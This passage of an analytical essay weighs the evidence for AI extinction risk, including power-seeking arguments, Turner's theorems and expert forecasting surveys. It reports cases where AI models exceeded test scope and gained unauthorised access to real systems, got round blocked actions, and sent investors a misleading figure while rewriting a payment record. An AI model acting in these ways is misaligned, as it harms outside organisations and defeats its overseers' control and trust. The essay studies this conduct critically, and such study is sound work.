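The best reply to Summerfield and colleagues comes from incidents that nobody staged. One occurred at their own institution, the UK AI Security Institute, during a test of how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

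Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million it picked out, and found no other case as severe. This is the kind of systematic count that Terrace made for Nim. But the rate is hard to interpret, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar.

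Less serious incidents are also informative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. The pattern is not limited to one company's models. MIRI mentions that when the developers of the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain actions, AI agents tried other commands.

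These incidents rebut the objection that models misbehave only in contrived stories. They are weaker evidence of power-seeking, because a simpler hypothesis explains most of them, namely that models pursue an assigned task too persistently and ignore limits that get in the way. A defender of instrumental convergence can fairly reply that breaking into a system to finish a task is a small case of seeking power as a means to an end. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour beyond what the task requires. If a model kept its access after finishing the task, or gathered resources it did not need for the task, over-persistence would be a much less plausible explanation.

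### Is instrumental convergence strong enough?

Even clear examples of AI systems seeking some power would leave a gap in the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
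- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad contends that the leading defences do not establish it. Money would help him achieve many goals, for example, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

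The best-known formal defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. We assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six orders. In the other four, an agent that cares mainly about long-run reward avoids shutdown. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would come first in only 1% of the orders. In this sense, staying on and keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions.

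Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, 98% of the possible preference orders favour Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If we reject that conclusion because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, we also give up the method of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

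A more general problem with counting reward functions is that training does not pick one at random. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values that person places on the two outcomes produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Hadshar cites a later result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that extends the argument to agents that learn a goal in training. Thorstad expects many of the same objections to apply to theorems built on Turner's.

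Thorstad also doubts that language models would misunderstand human wishes badly enough to cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The 2026 experiments answer this last point well, because they show that a model may recognise a wrong in one run and assist with it in another. Lynch and colleagues built another scenario in which a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment from investors. In one run GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading figure and rewrote the record of the payment. In a similar run it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. A model's statements about what it would do are therefore limited evidence of what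 it will do, whether it expresses a desire for power or horror at the thought of harming people.

A second reply is that Thorstad's third claim, which concerns a wide range of agents, may be stronger than the argument needs. In the version of the argument that Thorstad examines, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Differences as wide as those in Gray Swan's tracker count against the third claim but are compatible with Carlsmith's. A single dangerous system might be enough if it were sufficiently powerful and other systems could not stop it.

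Even so, Thorstad's criticism of the proofs is persuasive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors. The strong form of instrumental convergence has been neither proved nor disproved, and the experiments and incidents so far don't come close to demonstrating it.

### Successive premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises: (1) it will become possible to build powerful AI agents, (2) there will be strong incentives to build them, (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power, (5) the problem will grow until humanity is disempowered, and (6) this will be a catastrophe. The experiments bear mainly on the third and fourth premises. Evidence of cheating and evidence of power-seeking support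 different premises, so it is misleading to describe them as two lines that converge on catastrophe.

Suppose an argument has three premises, and each has a probability of 80% if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. Experiments that made the first premise certain would raise that probability only to 64%.

Now suppose that three studies each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are conditionally independent and all bear directly on the conclusion, they raise its probability from 51% to 97%. If each study instead bears on a different premise, each premise rises from 80% to 92%, and the probability that all three are true rises to only 79%. (These figures treat the conclusion as true only if all three premises are. In reality AI could cause a catastrophe by another route, such as deliberate misuse.)

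### Do the theoretical arguments share a premise?

Defenders of the AI risk hypothesis can answer that their case does not depend on a single chain of premises. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six serious arguments and notes that one could believe any of them without believing the others, though they overlap significantly.

The arguments for AI risk may share a very important premise, that advanced AI will differ so much from earlier technologies and present AI systems that we can learn little from experience with them. If a critic points out that past predictions of technological catastrophe failed, or that current models rarely seek power, a defender can reply that a sufficiently capable system would behave differently. If this shared premise is wrong, several of the arguments could fail together.

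Hadshar suggests that current systems may not show power-seeking because they are not yet capable or goal-directed enough. This is plausible, but if the absence of power-seeking in today's systems is no evidence against the hypothesis, then observing power-seeking in them would be no evidence for it. The absence leaves the odds unchanged only if power-seeking today is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, and in that case observing it also has a likelihood ratio of 1. Anyone who takes the blackmail experiments as confirmation must therefore count honest behaviour in similar experiments as some evidence against the hypothesis.

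Still, the premise is reasonable. A machine that could do most human intellectual work would differ from the telephone or the television in ways that matter here, and no such machine has existed before. Researchers can also test the premise gradually, by measuring how behaviour changes as systems become more capable. The results so far are mixed. A study that Hadshar cites found that when the stated goal was flawed, more capable agents strayed further from the intended one, sometimes suddenly. In Gray Swan's tests, however, one of the most capable models cheated least.

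### When the arguments change and the conclusion stays

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, raised a different concern, that the arguments for prioritising AI had changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the alignment problem as the main source of danger and assumed that AI capabilities would probably jump suddenly rather than improve gradually. Later writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, dropped the sudden jump but kept the focus on alignment. Others emphasised misuse, or the possibility that AI would make great-power war more likely. Adamczewski thought it would help to clarify which arguments actually motivate people who prioritise AI.

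If people keep a conclusion after giving up their original reasons for it, they may have held it on other grounds and looked for arguments afterwards. In that case, the new arguments would add little support for it.

One of the two changes that Adamczewski describes is an argument from gradual progress, which needs one assumption fewer than Bostrom's did. Whewell complained of theories that grew more complicated to survive, as when chemists gave phlogiston a negative weight, but this change makes the theory simpler. The other change adds misuse and war, which are separate dangers. They may be good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't make it more likely that misaligned systems will seek power. Arguments about them also sometimes rely on the older assumptions. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary noted that worries about an arms race depend on people expecting a sudden growth in capabilities,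 which would give an advantage to whoever achieved it first.

### Can anyone safely test a claim about extinction?

Nobody should run the most direct test of whether an AI system would cause human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) add that even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. They therefore ask what a theoretical model would need in order to evaluate the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

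Their method is to ask, for each step of an argument, what a model must contain to represent it. For example, a model with a stationary Moon cannot be used to assess the claim that a rocket will miss because the Moon moves. Applied to the argument for extinction, the method gives several conditions. People and harm cannot be basic elements of the model, because part of the argument is that such concepts are hard to specify. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and some outcome must represent human extinction. The agent must also have a way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through others.

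The boat-racing game does not meet all the conditions because a crashed boat is not an adequate stand-in for extinction. Turner's rooms don't meet them either, since they contain no people. A model that met all the conditions would be very complicated, and a rigorous proof would require experts to work out the agent's best strategy for each goal and show that it was close to optimal. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, whether or not it is real. A model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments, but an experiment on extreme optimisation would need an agent capable of it.

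## Do expert surveys add an independent line of evidence?

Nobody can safely test whether AI would cause human extinction, so people who want a probability usually ask experts. The answers add an independent line of evidence only if the experts know something beyond the published arguments and experiments.

### What do experts estimate?

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. In its main question on extinction, reproduced in its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the mean of the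 1,321 answers was 16.2% and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

Perrin's thirteen methods gave nearly the same value for Avogadro's number. The surveyed researchers' estimates of AI risk vary almost as widely as possible, and the most one can say about the group is that half put the risk at 5% or more.

Newer surveys have asked different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. This suggests serious concern, but a researcher could favour a slowdown to limit unemployment or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

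The newest estimates of catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) drew on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

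In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a probability by 2100 of 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to extinction. The panelists also disagree a good deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

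The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how far experts and skilled forecasters can differ. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters exchanged arguments. Hadshar and the institute reported that domain experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while superforecasters gave 2.13%. For human extinction from any cause, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* gives 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

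The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Five conditionally independent lines of evidence with a ratio of 3 each would be just enough.

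It isn't obvious which group to trust. The experts know more about AI, and the superforecasters have better forecasting records, though not on questions like this one. The tournament's experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Still, the superforecasters had months to consider the experts' arguments and remained much less worried. Anyone who counts the experts' estimates as evidence for a high risk should also count the superforecasters' lower estimates as evidence against it.

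### Do Karnofsky's forecasts agree?

The fullest attempt to combine different methods in this debate concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected several ways of forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* relies on converging evidence, though it does not use the word "consilience". Three of its methods gave probabilities for particular years.

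| Method | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The biological anchors method estimates the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. The semi-informative priors method uses only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they have devoted to it, and their lack of success so far. It ignores nearly everything about how AI works.

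The three methods roughly agree about 2036 but not about 2100. The odds of transformative AI by 2100 are 4 to 1 in favour on one method and 4 to 1 against on another, a sixteenfold difference. Karnofsky answers that semi-informative priors bear on the burden of proof, meaning how sceptical we should be before looking at the details. In the terms used earlier, they supply the prior odds, so we have no reason to expect them to match the other estimates.

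That is reasonable, but it leaves only two methods to compare, and neither is very precise. Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological anchors forecast, thought that probabilities from about 2% to 45% could be defensible for 2036. Almost any survey result would have fallen within that range, so it means little that this one did. The survey figures are also unstable. Karnofsky notes that slightly different questions produced much later dates.

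In 2022, outside reviewers looking for faults in the post pointed out that six of the nine pieces behind the table were Open Philanthropy analyses, and that Karnofsky had not said how much weight he gave each. They still thought the overall forecast was reasonable. Karnofsky had disclosed the connection, and Open Philanthropy had asked outside economists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers to review several of the reports. Outside review can catch mistakes, but the reports still aren't independent of each other if colleagues wrote them all with the same assumptions.

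Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but rejected their conclusion that everyone should wait for a mature field of experts. He argued that there might not be time, that publishing the claims was a good way to attract rebuttals, and that someone who always insisted on a consensus would never be among the first to act on an important problem. He was willing to accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" if the alternative was failing to act when it mattered most. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't make the forecasts any more independent. Even complete agreement about dates would support only the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that it will become possible to build powerful AI agents.

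### Counting the same evidence twice

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) includes the arguments that AI agents will pursue goals incompatible with human welfare, that humans will lose control as AI speeds up events, and that AI will help people build other dangerous technologies. The tenth argument, from expert opinion, is that the people best placed to judge, including AI researchers and forecasters, often put the existential risk from AI between 0.4% and 5%.

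According to a footnote, the arguments often do not use independent evidence, and some describe the same path to catastrophe with different concepts. For eight of the arguments, the list also names people who have discussed them favourably. Joe Carlsmith or the AI researcher Richard Ngo is named under five of those eight.

The tenth argument overlaps with the others in a different way, because experts may have formed their opinions by considering the other nine. Suppose a reader and an expert both start with a probability of 10% and both read an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each should now have a probability of 25%. If the reader then learns the expert's estimate and treats it as further evidence with a ratio of 3, the reader counts the argument twice and ends up at 50%.

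If the expert had instead said 40%, we would have learned something. The odds would be 2 to 3, twice what the argument alone supports, so if the expert reasoned correctly, they must have further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The independent part of an expert's opinion is what remains after we remove the evidence we already have.

We can rarely make this subtraction with survey answers, because surveys record only the final figure. An expert who answers 5% may have started at 0.5% and seen evidence that raised that estimate tenfold, or may have started at 20% and found the evidence reassuring.

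Kauk's main experiment is an extreme case of agreement without independence. It put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, with five runs at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human respondents gave. Newer models agreed even more closely. If the models were conditionally independent judges, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls.

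Human experts have a better claim to independence, if only because they disagree so much, but they react to the same events. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. In the first survey, they gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, and in the second, by 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably contributed to the change.

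Surveying other professions doesn't solve the problem either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years, and that a sizable minority fear it will escape human control. People in national security may understand better than AI researchers how governments would respond, but on the technical question of whether AI systems will seek power, most of them probably depend on the same researchers and news reports as everyone else.

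### Wording and selective response

AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and the version about the next hundred years, but 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. The more specific question may have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

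The format of the answer can matter much more. In one experiment that the *FAQ* discusses, researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that this is a single surprising finding so far, and that someone who meant a tiny probability would have written 0% or 1% instead of 5%. The second point is fair, but people whose answers can shift that much in response to examples do not seem to have had a definite probability in mind.

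Open questions give a different impression again. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers. The team asked them what worried them most about AI, without suggesting answers (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% prioritised existential risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of those surveyed thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. These results don't contradict the 5% median, since a person may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But they show that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first unless someone brings it up.

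Survey results can also depend on who is asked and who agrees to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the results would overstate concern.

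Self-selected audiences can be far more worried than researchers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). At a summit on existential security that year, the median estimate among 59 attendees was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* observed that people who worry mainly about AI's present harms would be unlikely to attend such an event.

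AI Impacts has good evidence that alarmed researchers didn't produce its median. Its invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, and only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the subject.

This last result largely rules out one rival explanation, but it makes the survey less useful as independent evidence. The group that had thought least about the subject included people who couldn't remember having thought about it at all. Their answer of 5% can hardly reflect much private knowledge, and may mean only that they thought catastrophe unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Those who had thought about it most gave similar or somewhat higher answers, but they are also the most likely to have read the arguments.

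### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. They have neither for extinction from AI, so they rely on subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments to defer to it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, arguing that putting a number on the claim makes it sound scientific.

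A good record on ordinary questions doesn't remove the difficulty. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. If a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025, and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Someone could therefore overestimate rare events by a factor of fifty and still have an excellent record. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that were too low.

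The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that weak evidence is still evidence. Grace points out that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true. If seeing nearly every researcher answer zero would have lowered our probability of extinction, the answers they actually gave should raise it at least a little. Grace also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to regulate a technology already depends on an implicit estimate of its dangers.

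This answer justifies taking the surveys into account, but not treating 5% as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which seems right because informed people's estimates run from 0.12% to 20%.

Defenders of expert opinion can also say that some experts have unpublished evidence. Employees of AI companies see models before their release and learn of incidents before the public does. This is probably the strongest reason to think expert opinion adds anything new. But these employees are a small fraction of the 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, and their answers aren't separated from the rest in the median. Those who work on safety may also be a skewed sample, since they may have joined these companies because they were already worried.

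### How could a survey detect independent judgment?

Surveys could ask about evidence as well as conclusions. Respondents could state what probability they started with, which arguments and experiments they know, and how much each changed their minds. They could also say whether unpublished evidence influenced them, without revealing what it was. A separate question could ask how likely an experimental result would have been if the AI risk hypothesis were false. That likelihood is part of the likelihood ratio, and readers can't work it out from a respondent's final probability alone.

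It also matters whether experts see arguments before or after they give their estimates. Researchers studying AI risks in late 2025 used the Delphi method, which collects ratings over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that experts see their peers' reasoning between rounds and can revise their answers. This may improve the final estimates, but it also makes them less independent, so the first round is better for anyone who wants separate judgments. It would be better still to randomise the order. Researchers could show the main arguments to half of a representative sample before asking for a probability, and to the other half afterwards. The difference between the groups would show how much the arguments alone change people's estimates.

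Asking respondents to predict their colleagues' answers would also help. Someone whose own estimate differs sharply from that prediction isn't just repeating the common view. But researchers must report these predictions carefully. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of a question that asked for one.

A better analysis could start with the 1.7 million words of written reasons that Murphy and colleagues collected from the LEAP panelists. Researchers could sort the forecasts by the evidence each panelist cites and check whether panelists who rely on different evidence reach similar estimates. They could also score the panelists on shorter-term questions that bear on the risk, such as whether models will keep unauthorised access after finishing a task.

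Kauk suggests testing language models more directly, by withholding published estimates of AI risk from a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives a similar answer. Human experts can't be tested this way because they can't be made to forget what other experts have said.
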